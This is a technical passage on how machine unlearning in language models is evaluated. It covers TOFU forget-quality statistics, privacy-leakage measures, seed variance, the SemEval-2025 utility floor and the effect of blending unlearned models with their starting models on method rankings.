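Here q is the question, ã is a paraphrase of the right answer, and the five â are wrong answers in the same format. The exponents correct for length, so that a long answer doesn't look unlikely just because it has more tokens. For a question about an author's genre, the paraphrase might end in "Historical Fiction" and a wrong answer in "Romance". If the corrected probabilities are 0.8 for the right answer and 0.4 on average for the wrong ones, R is 0.5. R tends to be low for a model that has learned the answer, and is near 1 for a model that gives similar probabilities to the right and wrong answers.

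Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact training sentence more than that of other wordings of the same fact. They use a ratio because raw probabilities can differ even between two retain models.

The next step is to compute R on every forget-set question for both the unlearned model and the retain model, which gives two lists of ratios. For any value x, let F_U(x) be the share of the unlearned model's ratios at or below x, and F_R(x) the same share for the retain model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two:

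$$D=\max_x |F_U(x)-F_R(x)|$$

If 38% of the unlearned model's ratios and 50% of the retain model's are at or below 0.8, the gap at x = 0.8 is 0.12. If no other value of x gives a larger gap, D is 0.12. Unlike a comparison of averages, D would usually reveal a model that had over-unlearned half the questions and kept the rest.

The last step converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. A value near 1 counts as good forgetting, and a value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the two models.

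### The same gap with more questions

The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the gap. For two lists of n ratios each, the test rejects equality at significance level α when

$$D>c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},\qquad c(\alpha)=\sqrt{-\tfrac12\ln\frac{\alpha}{2}}$$

At α = 0.05, c is about 1.36. Solving for the α at which a given gap is just significant gives

$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

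The number of questions is in the exponent, so with ten times as many questions the same gap has a far smaller p-value. The approximation breaks down for small samples. With 40 questions and a gap of 0.12 it gives 1.12, which can't be a probability. It is only the first term of a longer series,

$$p=2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{k-1}e^{-k^2nD^2}$$

and the full series gives 0.94. The table applies it to TOFU's three forget sets.

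| Questions in the forget set | Gap that reaches p = 0.05 | p for a gap of 0.12 | p for a gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

A gap of about 0.12 indicates near-perfect forgetting on the smallest set and clear failure on the largest. With 40 questions, the gap can only be a multiple of 0.025, so the nearest possible value is 0.125, for which the series gives 0.91. Forget qualities from different forget sets therefore can't be compared, even for the same method and model.

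*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 40-question set and describes it as close to the upper bound of 1. By the series above, 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 0.10. On 400 questions, the same gap would have a p-value of 0.04, which is a failure by the usual threshold. The method may well be effective, but a score of 0.99 on 40 questions is weak evidence of that.

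Small differences between high scores mean even less. Maini and colleagues ran the test on pairs of retain models fine-tuned on different shares of the data, using questions that neither model had seen. One pair, tested on at most 40 questions, scored 0.77, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.15. An unlearned model that scores 0.99 is not measurably better than one that scores 0.77, because two retain models can score 0.77 when compared with each other.

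A high p-value also doesn't prove that two models are the same. It only means that the test found no difference, and a test with 40 questions would usually miss a true gap of 0.2. To support a claim of equality, researchers would have to say in advance how large a gap they would tolerate, then show with enough questions that the true gap is smaller. The p-values are probably also high because the formula assumes two independent lists, while both models answer the same questions. Their ratios therefore tend to rise and fall together, which makes the gap smaller than it would be for independent lists.

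Forget quality doesn't detect every kind of over-unlearning either. Maini and colleagues point out that a model that outputs gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model that never learned the answers. In their experiments with the larger forget sets, the checkpoints with high forget quality were unusable. They therefore recommend reading forget quality together with utility.

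None of the four baseline methods passed the test on the smallest forget set, which should be the easiest. With 40 questions and 32 per update, five epochs give at most ten updates, compared with more than sixty for the 400-question set. When the number of epochs is fixed, a larger forget set therefore means both more training and a stricter test. However, too little training may not fully explain the failures, since no method reached 0.05 even after ten epochs.

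In some runs with GradDiff, and with training towards "I don't know", forget quality first rose sharply as utility dropped, then declined as utility recovered. A researcher who stopped at the peak of forget quality would report a very different model from one who let the run finish.

### Privacy leakage

A target of 0.5 for membership inference seems to need no retain model, but it does need unseen records that resemble the forget set in every other way. If the forget set is last year's news and the unseen articles are this year's, a test can partly separate them by date and topic, even when the model saw neither. As Dorna and colleagues note, well-matched data is hard to put together, so benchmarks often use the retain model's AUC as the target, though the SemEval contest kept 0.5.

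MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, reports the relative difference from the retain model and keeps its sign:

$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}}$$

The AUC here is the chance that a random unseen passage looks more like training data than a random forget-set passage. A starting model that has memorised the forget set therefore has an AUC near 0 and a privacy leakage near −100%. Negative leakage means under-unlearning, while positive leakage means over-unlearning, because the forget-set passages now look less like training data than text the model has never seen. A low-recall score has no such sign, so a developer can't use it to tell when training has gone too far.

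The sign of the leakage score is easier to interpret than its size. If the retain model's AUC is 0.5, leakage ranges from −100% to +100%. If it is 0.6, leakage ranges from −100% for the worst under-unlearning to only +67% for the worst over-unlearning. A model with an AUC of 0.5, which meets a chance-level target, would then have a leakage of −17% and count as under-unlearned against the retain model.

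Membership inference also gives unstable results. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures on 60 models, half of which had learned the target facts. The four membership tests separated the two halves well, scoring 0.81 to 0.93 out of 1, though a version of the truth ratio did best with 0.95. They then compressed unlearned models to four-bit numbers, a routine step that saves memory and adds no knowledge. The membership tests scored only 0.48 to 0.61 for stability under compression, compared with 0.92 for the truth ratio. A model that shows almost no leakage when tested may therefore leak again once someone compresses it for use.

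### Eight methods under two targets

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU's 400-question forget set. Without closeness to the retain model in the ranking, GradDiff rose from last place to first, and SimNPO fell from first to sixth. They measured closeness by comparing each unlearned model with the retain model on the four membership tests. The forgetting score combines four measures of how little the model still recalls, and higher always counts as better. The utility score combines TOFU's own utility measure with a check that answers about the forgotten authors are not gibberish. The table gives the three scores and their harmonic means.

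| Method | Forgetting | Closeness to retain model | Utility | Mean of all three | Mean without closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
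| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 (recalculated) |

Without closeness, AltPO also moves up to second place and IdkDPO to third. AltPO trains the model to give plausible false answers, and IdkDPO is a preference-based method that teaches it to say "I don't know".

The retain model's rank shows the problem with the ranking that leaves out closeness. Dorna and colleagues give the model a score of 0.58 in both of their tables, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is about 0.47, so the second 0.58 looks carried over from the first table. With 0.47, the retain model would rank below six of the eight methods. Since the retain model is the result unlearning is meant to produce, this ranking measures progress towards some other goal.

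GradDiff's forgetting score shows the same thing without any averaging. The target, the retain model, scored 0.31. The starting model scored 0.00, which is 0.31 away, and GradDiff ended 0.66 away, more than twice as far.

Including closeness only partly solves the problem, because the forgetting score in the same average still favours the lowest possible recall. A model with perfect closeness, perfect utility and a forgetting score of 0.60 would get 0.82, well above the retain model's 0.58. A developer could therefore raise the combined score by reducing recall below the retain model's level in any way that the membership tests don't detect. The tuning used only forgetting and utility, so it may also have favoured versions that recalled less than the retain model.

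Two models trained toward the same reply can differ greatly in how much knowledge they retain. IdkNLL and IdkDPO both teach a model to say "I don't know". IdkNLL, which simply trains on such replies, scored 0.08 for forgetting, so the right answers remained easy to recover from the model's probabilities. IdkDPO scored 0.56, well past the retain model's score.

### How certain the reference is

The retain model depends on random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so a different random seed produces a different retain model. The discussion so far has ignored this. Cho and colleagues compared three retain models on the question about the father's profession. The first gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30%, the second 6% and the third 0.2%. Their probabilities for "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" were closer, at 15%, 41% and 18%.

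These differences were small compared with the distance to the unlearned models. After five epochs of unlearning with each of five methods, none of the resulting models gave any of the first retain model's ten most likely answers a probability above about one in a million. Across the forget sets, no method reduced FADE to the level measured between retain models with different seeds. With gradient ascent and GradDiff, the distance grew as training continued. Uncertainty about the reference can make it hard to compare two methods that are both close to the target, but it can't explain distances this large.

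The reference answers matter more. Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the 40-question forget set and then computed forget quality on a logarithmic scale, where zero is best. With TOFU's paraphrased answers, the score improved from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 after. With the original answers instead, the same unlearned model's score dropped to −31.05, and in the examples they print, it still recited the answers word for word. The drop is informative, but −31.05 can't be the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, as they describe it, because even two completely separate lists of 40 ratios give a p-value of only about 10⁻²³. More paraphrases would help, though the same fact can still appear in wordings nobody included.

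The starting model depends on a seed too. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. Many researchers use one starting model and repeat only the unlearning. With I starting models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

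$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{1}{I}\Big(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\Big)$$

where σ²_train is the variance due to the starting model's seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning run. More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. For UNSIR, one of the methods, the two variances in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 and 22.9. Ten unlearning runs on one starting model leave a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, and even infinitely many would leave 6.2. One run on each of ten starting models brings it down to 2.5.

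Some methods vary far more across starting models. A corrected version of SSD, which shrinks the parameters that matter most for the forget set, always gives the same result from the same starting model, so researchers have seen no reason to run it more than once. But across different starting models, its forget-set accuracy had a variance of 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 points. Lanyon and colleagues had fixed an error in the published code without retuning the method, and the lack of retuning may have made it less stable. Other methods, such as training on random labels, hardly varied when the target was a whole class.

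The team also tried five seeds on TOFU's smallest forget set. For some methods, including gradient ascent, forget quality varied across seeds over nearly its full possible range. Part of that spread probably comes from the p-value itself, which on 40 questions falls from 0.76 to 0.05 as the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.30.

The variation among unlearned models in this study comes from the starting model's seed. In the image experiments, the retrained models that serve as the reference typically varied less. The study is therefore strong evidence against ranking methods from one starting model, but only weak evidence that the reference itself changes much from seed to seed.

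The NeurIPS contest dealt with randomness by comparing whole distributions of models. Its organisers trained 512 models from scratch without the forget set, and ran each team's method 512 times to produce as many unlearned models. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct age class. This gave one distribution of confidence for the retrained models and another for the unlearned ones. An attacker then looked for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best told the two apart. From the attacker's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), the organisers estimated

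$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\Big\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\Big\}$$

where δ is a small constant. If δ is negligible and the attacker is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, ε̂ is 2.2. If it is wrong 40% of the time, ε̂ is 0.4, which means much better unlearning. Each photograph earned points that halved with every increase of 0.5 in ε̂. The organisers averaged the points and multiplied the result by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to retraining, on both the retain set and new test data.

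Triantafillou and colleagues later checked whether the ranking of the leading methods depended on how the evaluation was run. Their most rigorous version trained fresh models for each of twenty repeats, more than 20,000 retrained models in all. The ranking stayed stable in versions that saved compute by reusing the same models or resampling from a smaller pool. The exception was the version that used the least compute, which produced every unlearned model from a single starting model. It underestimated one of the leading entries, whose method adds no random noise of its own. The contest had used this version to rank its 1,121 teams. The ranking's stability therefore depends on having several starting models, which agrees with what Lanyon and colleagues found.

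The contest's measure of forgetting also often gave different results from the simplest comparison with a retain model, which uses average accuracy on the forget set. Several methods came about equally close to the retain models' average accuracy but received very different forgetting scores. A stopping rule that matches only this average can therefore produce a model that an attacker can easily distinguish from a retain model.

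### When nobody can train a retain model

Training a retain model on TOFU takes little compute. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU in about ten minutes. For facts that a large language model learned in its original training, producing a retain model would mean repeating that training without them, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Producing hundreds of such models is infeasible. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation that takes more compute than retraining defeats the purpose of unlearning.

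They suggest that developers might test a method thoroughly once and then trust it on new forget sets. That works only if performance carries over. When they tried the contest's methods on a dataset of handwritten characters, with the old settings or light retuning, only some of the leading entries still beat existing methods. Performance is probably less likely to carry over from TOFU to real knowledge, since Chew and colleagues found that knowledge from the original training fades more slowly than recently taught facts.

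Comparable unseen text can stand in for the retain model, as in the rules of Jang and Kurmanji and their colleagues, if such text exists. A model's own past can also serve as a reference. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, consider a developer who receives one deletion request after another. Once request i is complete, they want its forget loss to stay near the level it had reached:

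$$\big|L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_i)\big|\le\epsilon_i$$

where θ_i stands for the parameters at the end of that request and ε_i for a tolerance. The limit applies in both directions, because a rise in the loss would bring back deleted material and a further fall would over-unlearn it, possibly at the expense of utility. Their method approximates this by blocking updates that would change how the model processes earlier forget sets, so it needs neither a retain model nor the deleted data. But it preserves whatever the first stopping decision achieved, good or bad. If request i stopped too early, the constraint holds the model at a point where it still remembers.

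A developer with none of these references can still measure recall and try to reduce it. That target does not penalise damage to the rest of the model, so the developer has to add a separate requirement for utility.

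## Minimum utility as a condition of entry

The simplest such requirement is a utility floor. Benchmarks set floors because a badly damaged model recalls very little, and some scoring formulas give high scores for that. The public page for SemEval-2025 Task 4, *Unlearning sensitive content from Large Language Models*, lists scores for four standard unlearning methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. After gradient ascent, the model scored 26.9% on a general knowledge test where guessing gives about 25%, but 0.394 overall. After NPO, it scored 46.3% on the same test and 0.188 overall. Bronec and Helcl (2025), in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, evaluated the starting model without any unlearning, and it scored 0.170 overall. Without a floor, gradient ascent would have ranked above the team that finished fourth.

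### The SemEval contest

For the contest described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) collected 393 machine-written short stories to stand in for copyrighted fiction, 405 invented biographies with fake phone numbers, addresses and social security numbers, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned two versions of the open language model OLMo, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorise all 1,387 documents. About half were to be forgotten and half retained.

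Teams developed their methods on a public portion of the documents and submitted code rather than models. The organisers ran the code on hidden forget and retain sets and discarded any run that exceeded a time limit. If they had released the hidden retain set, a team could have trained a fresh OLMo on it and submitted what is in effect the retain model. Twenty-four teams took part, and each could make up to five submissions, of which only the best eligible one counted.

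The final score is the plain average of three numbers:

$$S=\frac{T+M+U}{3},\qquad M=1-2\,|\text{AUC}-0.5|$$

The task score T is the harmonic mean of twelve results. For each kind of document, the organisers tested whether the model could complete passages and answer questions, on both the forget set and the retain set. They subtracted the forget-set results from 1, so a higher result is always better. M is the membership-inference score, which is 1 when the test does no better than chance at separating seen from unseen text and 0 when it separates them perfectly. U is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

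Gradient ascent scored zero on T but 0.912 on M, because a broken model treats seen and unseen text similarly. Its MMLU accuracy was 0.269, roughly what guessing gives, so its final score, the average of the three, was 0.394. The formula penalises this damage very lightly, since reducing the starting model from its MMLU accuracy of 0.494 to guessing lowers U by about 0.24 and the final score by only 0.08, while T and M can each add up to 0.33. The organisers therefore excluded any 7B model with an MMLU accuracy below 0.371, which is 75% of 0.494.

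### How the floor decided first place

The 7B results below include the four highest-placed teams and SHA256, which the organisers disqualified.

| Team | Task score | Membership score | MMLU | Average | Share of starting MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 56% |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 90% |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 95% |
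| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 88% |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 98% |

SHA256 was ahead of AILS-NTUA by 0.137 on the task score and 0.047 on membership inference, but behind by 0.168 on MMLU, so its average across the three was 0.005 higher. The utility floor excluded SHA256, so AILS-NTUA won and, because prizes depended only on the 7B model, received the $1,000 first prize.

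Other floors would have produced other winners among these entries:

| Floor, as a share of starting MMLU | Winner | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 55% | SHA256 | 0.711 |
| 56% to 89% | AILS-NTUA | 0.706 |
| 90% to 95% | ZJUKLAB | 0.487 |
| 96% to 98% | Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.376 |

This recalculation assumes the teams would have submitted the same code whatever the floor. It also leaves out other disqualified entries, some of which might have qualified under a lower floor.

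A 55% floor requires an accuracy of 0.272, which SHA256 passes by 0.003. However, Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, measured the starting model's accuracy at 0.509, which would raise the floor to 0.280, and SHA256 would fail. The lead of 0.005 is also small. When Bronec and Helcl repeated their own method with five random seeds, the standard deviation of the final score ranged from 0.021 to 0.089, depending on the settings.

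The official floor is easier to defend than these margins suggest, because a model can get about a quarter of MMLU right by guessing. The starting model scored 0.244 above chance, and the floor allowed teams to lose half of that. AILS-NTUA kept 79% of it and SHA256 only 10%, so on this test SHA256's model was barely distinguishable from the one ruined by gradient ascent.

Rescaling U would have made the floor unnecessary for choosing between these two teams. If U were the share of above-chance accuracy that the model kept, AILS-NTUA would score 0.82 and SHA256 0.65. The floor partly compensated for an average that gave too little weight to utility.

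Agrawal and Huang may not have expected the damage. Their method trains only the lowest layers of the model, and in a local run of eight epochs on the public data, the model kept an MMLU accuracy of 0.410, well above the floor. They attribute the damage to the hidden dataset, which was about twice as large. This explanation is plausible because doubling the data at a fixed number of epochs roughly doubles the training, but they don't test it.

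ZJUKLAB had a similar surprise after merging an over-unlearned model with an under-unlearned one. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports a nearly perfect local AUC of 0.501, but the official membership score was 0.048. Ramakrishna and colleagues interpret the low score as incomplete removal, but the formula gives the same score for an AUC of 0.024 as for 0.976, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model was under-unlearned or over-unlearned.

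### Whether teams tuned their runs to the floor

Most 7B submissions had MMLU scores above the floor, and the rest formed a separate cluster below it. Ramakrishna and colleagues infer that teams deliberately tuned their runs to stop before MMLU fell below the floor. Teams had an incentive to do this. If more training keeps raising the other scores by more than it lowers MMLU, a team does best by submitting the last checkpoint above the floor.

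However, two clusters can form without any such tuning. *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Sun and Li, 2025) reports 153 runs on the 7B model across a grid of methods, learning rates and epochs. MMLU accuracy was at least 0.466 in 130 runs, 0.269 or lower in 20, and in between in three. All 23 runs below 0.466 lacked ordinary training on the retain set. Unlearning often either leaves MMLU accuracy almost intact or lowers it drastically, so a floor anywhere in the gap will have a cluster on each side.

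The leading teams also don't seem to have stopped training just before their models fell below the threshold, since the lowest MMLU accuracy among the top five was 0.436, well above 0.371. Teams may not have known the exact threshold. The contest's public page mentioned a "predetermined threshold" without giving its value. It listed gradient ascent and KL minimisation, both at 0.269, as discarded, but not gradient difference, which at 0.348 was also below 0.371. A team relying on that page would have placed the threshold somewhere between 0.269 and 0.348.

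There is better evidence that the rule influenced which runs teams kept. Sun and Li discarded their highest-scoring runs on the smaller model because MMLU accuracy had collapsed, which they thought went against the organisers' criteria. Their 7B results show how high such runs could score. One model with an MMLU accuracy of 0.229 has a listed final score of 0.543. That score seems to have been averaged twice, since the listed task score of 0.407 is exactly the final score that the contest's formula gives for a membership score of 0.991, an MMLU accuracy of 0.229 and a task score of zero. Even with its final score corrected to 0.41, the model scores more than twice as high as the settings they submitted, which scored 0.19 in the same local tests.

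Discarding such runs complies with the rule, and so does stopping early to stay above a floor that someone else has set. Protecting MMLU in particular, for example by training on similar exam questions, while other abilities declined would be closer to gaming. The organisers cannot tell from the clustered scores whether any team did this. They would need the teams' training logs and a second utility test that the teams had not known about.

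### The smaller model, with no floor

The organisers set no floor for the 1B model because its MMLU accuracy was close to chance from the start. Agrawal and Huang put it at 0.27. A floor at 75% of that score would have been about 0.20, so a model that guessed every answer would have passed.

SHA256 came second in this track with 0.652, behind AILS-NTUA with 0.688. The top five all had MMLU accuracies between 0.242 and 0.250, a range too narrow to change any final score by more than 0.003, so the ranking depended almost entirely on the task and membership scores. Agrawal and Huang describe their 1B model as keeping 88% of its baseline MMLU accuracy, but a model that guesses at random would keep about 93%.

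Some differences between the two tracks have causes other than the utility floor. Bronec and Helcl's team, Atyaephyra, did poorly with the 7B model, where a bug ended the run after three epochs instead of twenty. They fixed the bug in time for the 1B evaluation and took third place.

### What a floor leaves unmeasured

Ren and colleagues define utility as the ability to respond accurately to any input outside the forget set. A minimum utility requirement tests only one sample of those inputs, so a model can pass and still fail on others. Ramakrishna and colleagues mention reports that AILS-NTUA's winning model produced garbage tokens on specific prompts. MMLU may not reveal this problem, and such output can even improve forget-set scores, because nonsense in place of a deleted phone number counts as perfect forgetting.

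The choice of utility test can reverse the order of the teams. For each of the top five 7B models, the table compares the MMLU score with the average share of retain-set questions the model answered correctly.

| Team | MMLU | Retain-set questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.485 | 0.43 |
| iShumei-Chinchunmei | 0.481 | 0.42 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.471 | 0.67 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.443 | 0.86 |
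| YNU | 0.436 | 0.97 |

YNU's model has the lowest MMLU accuracy but the best memory of the retain set, while the two models with the highest MMLU accuracy lost more than half of the answers they should have kept. Heavy training on the retain documents may explain part of this, because it protects those facts but not necessarily anything else.

SHA256 is the extreme case. A harmonic mean of 0.964 over twelve results requires each to be at least about 0.69, so its model must have performed well on the retain set. A floor on retain-set accuracy could have admitted this model, which the MMLU floor excluded. Someone who needs a model only for questions about those documents might reasonably prefer SHA256's version, but hardly anyone who wants a general assistant would.

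Even as a test of general ability, MMLU covers little of what people use a chatbot for. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, and the model doesn't have to write a sentence. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods for making an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn hazardous biology. They measured utility with three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and two tests that require written answers, one on school mathematics and one on following instructions.

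NPO and RMU had similar multiple-choice scores, but NPO did much worse on the written tests. DPO, which trains the model to decline questions about the forget set, had no clear advantage over NPO on MMLU, yet its written answers remained about as good as the starting model's. A minimum MMLU score would therefore barely distinguish these methods, although users would notice a large difference. Fan and colleagues recommend using both multiple-choice and written tests. Their results cover one model and one subject, and a developer who needs translation or medical advice would have to add tests of those.

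Utility can also mean fluency. A gibberish check like the one Dorna and colleagues include in their utility score might have detected the winning SemEval model's garbage tokens.

### Dropping models that lose a fifth of their utility

Floors also affect studies of the tests. When Dorna and colleagues checked how well measures of forgetting hold up when models are compressed, they started with about 400 unlearned models and dropped those that had lost more than 20% of their utility, reasoning that nobody would use them. They also dropped models that had not forgotten enough on the measure being studied.

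When Dorna and colleagues removed the utility filter, the measures became less stable under compression. Some models appeared to regain forgotten knowledge after compression on several measures with the filter, and on every measure without it. The team kept the filter because it matches how researchers usually report unlearning. Their stability figures therefore describe models in fairly good condition and are probably too optimistic for damaged ones.

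The unlearning methods were ranked without this minimum-utility filter. A threshold of 0.80 on the combined utility score would have excluded RMU, which ranked second with a utility of 0.61. In the version of the ranking that leaves out closeness to the retain model, the same threshold would have changed the winner from GradDiff, which missed it by 0.01 with a utility of 0.79, to AltPO.

### For and against floors

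The best argument for a floor is that it resembles the decision a deployer actually makes. A hospital that wants a chatbot to forget certain patient records first asks which versions still work well enough for its staff, and then chooses the one that has forgotten most. In symbols, with S(c) as the safety score of checkpoint c and U(c) as its utility, the hospital solves

$$\max_c\; S(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(c)\ge u_{\min}$$

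Unlike a minimum, an average lets enough forgetting make up for any loss of utility. This is how SHA256's model could score higher than a working one even though it was nearly guessing. If the organisers fix the minimum in advance, contestants also can't choose the number that suits them.

However, a floor means that a tiny difference in utility can decide whether a submission wins or is excluded. In one of Bronec and Helcl's 7B settings, MMLU accuracy after 20 epochs averaged 0.370 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.054. The same code could easily pass with one seed and fail with another. Organisers can reduce the role of luck by running each submission several times, but this takes several times as much compute.

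The minimum is also hard to justify. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose 75% of starting accuracy and Dorna and colleagues chose 80% of starting utility, but neither team bases its figure on what users need. A hospital could base one on, for instance, the error rate its staff can tolerate, but a public benchmark serves many users with different needs. Its organisers can instead publish the winner under a range of minimums. For SemEval, this would have shown AILS-NTUA winning at every minimum from 56% to 89%, which supports its first place more strongly than a lead at 75% alone. Comparing methods at equal utility avoids a sharp cutoff, but requires results from more than one checkpoint per method.

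## Comparing methods at equal utility and along whole curves

Researchers can compare methods at equal utility even with only one finished model from each. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, mix part of the starting model back into each unlearned model until enough utility returns, then compare how much of the knowledge meant to be forgotten remains. They call the procedure Unlearning with Control.

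### Blending the starting model back in

The mixing happens in the parameters. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the starting model and θ_u for those of the unlearned model, the blended model has

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_u$$

With α at 0 this is the starting model, and with α at 1 it is the unlearned model. Lowering α repairs some of the damage from unlearning but also brings back some of the forgotten material. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the largest α at which the blend still keeps more than a share τ of the starting model's score R on the data it should retain:

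$$\alpha^*=\max\{\alpha : R(\theta_\alpha)>\tau R(\theta_0)\}$$

They set τ to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for a smaller model, Phi-1.5. To reach the right utility, they used blending instead of tuning each method, because blending needs no training and the scores changed fairly smoothly with α. Tuning would have needed a new run for every attempt, and small changes in the training settings often changed the models abruptly.

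Both the retained and the forgotten knowledge are measured by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer a model must see before it can finish the rest word for word. If the answer y has |y| tokens, and k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model completes it exactly, then

$$\text{ES}(y)=1-\frac{k}{|y|}$$

On the extraction strength measure, a model that completes a twenty-token answer from its first five tokens scores 0.75, and one that needs the first eighteen scores 0.10. Wang and colleagues compared five measures under four kinds of attack, including jailbreak prompts and brief retraining on the forgotten data. They chose extraction strength because its scores before and after an attack agreed best overall. Dorna and colleagues also ranked it first among twelve measures when they combined accuracy with stability.

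Because of how it is defined, extraction strength can understate how much of an answer a model reveals. If a model reproduces a twenty-token answer perfectly except for the nineteenth token, k is at least 19 and the score is at most 0.05.

The results below are for Llama-2-7B on TOFU, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors in the forget set. Each cell first gives the extraction strength on the forget set after blending (lower is better), then the share of the starting model's retained score that the blend kept.

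| Method | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.133 (91%) | 0.703 (94%) | 0.492 (85%) |
| GradDiff | 0.029 (90%) | 0.339 (90%) | 0.098 (94%) |
| KL Min | 0.052 (89%) | 0.095 (87%) | 0.279 (94%) |
| Training towards "I don't know" | 0.239 (91%) | 0.550 (93%) | 0.740 (91%) |
| NPO | 0.254 (89%) | 0.110 (87%) | 0.370 (94%) |
| RMU | 0.509 (91%) | 0.403 (86%) | 0.753 (95%) |

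Without blending, gradient ascent and NPO are hard to compare because they damage the retained data by different amounts. On the 5% split, gradient ascent erased both the forget set and the retained data, while NPO left 0.089 of the forget set and kept 60% of the retained score. After blending, gradient ascent left less of the forget set than NPO on the 1% split (0.133 versus 0.254) but much more on the 5% split (0.703 versus 0.110).

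One possible reason is that the number of epochs is fixed at five, so a larger forget set means more training steps. Gradient ascent then overshoots further, and the blend has to return almost to the starting model to recover its utility. But on Phi-1.5 the ranking changes the other way. NPO beats gradient ascent on the 1% split (0.126 to 0.375), and gradient ascent beats NPO on the 5% split (0.296 to 0.377). So overshooting does not fully explain the results, and neither method is better in general.

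Older methods do well in this comparison. GradDiff leaves the least on the 1% and 10% splits, and KL Min on the 5% split. Both needed a suitable weight λ on the retain term, and Wang and colleagues tried eight values from 1 to 100 to find it. With λ at 100, GradDiff would have left 0.733 on the 1% split, almost as much as the starting model.

They chose λ = 2 for GradDiff on every split. With λ = 4, GradDiff would have left 0.090 instead of 0.339 on the 5% split, moving it from third place to first if the other methods kept their settings.

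The stopping rule still affects the results after blending. Wang and colleagues stopped KL Min after different numbers of epochs and blended each of the resulting models. On the 5% split, the extraction strength remaining in Llama-2-7B was 0.581 after one epoch, 0.023 after two and 0.005 after three, compared with 0.095 after the default five. (Their tables abbreviate both early stopping and extraction strength as ES.)

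Early stopping also helped on the 10% split, where one epoch left 0.216 instead of 0.279. On the 1% split, the selected three-epoch blend left 0.103 of the exact answers, about twice the default's 0.052, but less of the paraphrased ones (0.040 against 0.091). The comparison of exact answers is uneven because the three-epoch blend kept all of the retained score and the default kept only 89%.

### How equal the utility is

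On the 10% split, retention after blending ranges from 85% for gradient ascent to 95% for RMU. Across the three splits, seven of the eighteen blends fall below the required 90%. The search procedure may be the cause. It starts at α = 0.5, moves up or down depending on whether the blend passes, and repeats. The published pseudocode returns the last α it tried, even if that blend failed.

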